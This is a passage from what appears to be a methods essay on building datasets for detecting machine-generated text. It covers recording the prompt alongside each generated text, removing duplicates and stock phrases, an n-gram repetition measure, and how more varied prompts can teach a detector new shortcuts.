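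The program records the prompt with the generated data, so researchers can later split a dataset by prompt. Many published datasets can't be split this way. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025) say in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* that they varied their prompts to avoid repeated phrasings, but they don't say how many prompts they used or whether the outputs became more varied.

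An exploration mode generates a small sample for the builder to inspect before paying for the full dataset. Afterwards, the program removes duplicates, texts in the wrong language, and stock phrases such as "As a language model". It also shortens texts so that the human and machine halves have similar lengths. It strips spaces and line breaks only from the beginning and end of a text, so it would apparently have missed the ones inside M4's arXiv abstracts.

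Sarvazyan and colleagues list seven kinds of bias that the tool addresses: length, topic, structure, encoding, language, statements by a model that it is a model, and different treatment of a supplied opening. Repeated wording caused by a template isn't on the list. The tool does measure repetition, using the share of word sequences of length n that are not unique:

repetitionₙ = 100 × (1 − unique sequences / all sequences)

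When applied to one text at a time, this check finds repetition within an answer but misses an opening phrase that occurs once in every answer. The tool's simple classifier, which uses word and character counts, is more likely to detect such a phrase, though the builder still has to find out which words it relies on.

### What the variety costs

More varied prompts make the human and machine texts harder to match. Li and colleagues drew prompts without regard to domain, so a prompt could ask for a more casual and friendly version of a legal document or a passage of scripture. Hardly any human texts in those domains are written that way, so a detector can learn a new shortcut, that casual legal prose is machine-written. In the illustrative design, articles for young readers would cause the same problem if all the human articles were for adults. The builder could avoid this by adding human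 articles for young readers or choosing a style that already occurs in the human half.

Key points contain more of the original than a headline does, so the builder should report results for each kind of material as well as the average.

Cleaning also takes longer, because lead-ins such as "Sure, here is a", which Li and colleagues removed, are likely to vary more. A manual review like RAID's, with 10 texts for every combination of 20 prompts and four models, would mean reading 800 texts per domain.

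Even a carefully crossed set of prompts reflects its author's guesses about what people ask language models for, so a detector that does well on the held-out prompts may still do worse on requests the author didn't think of.
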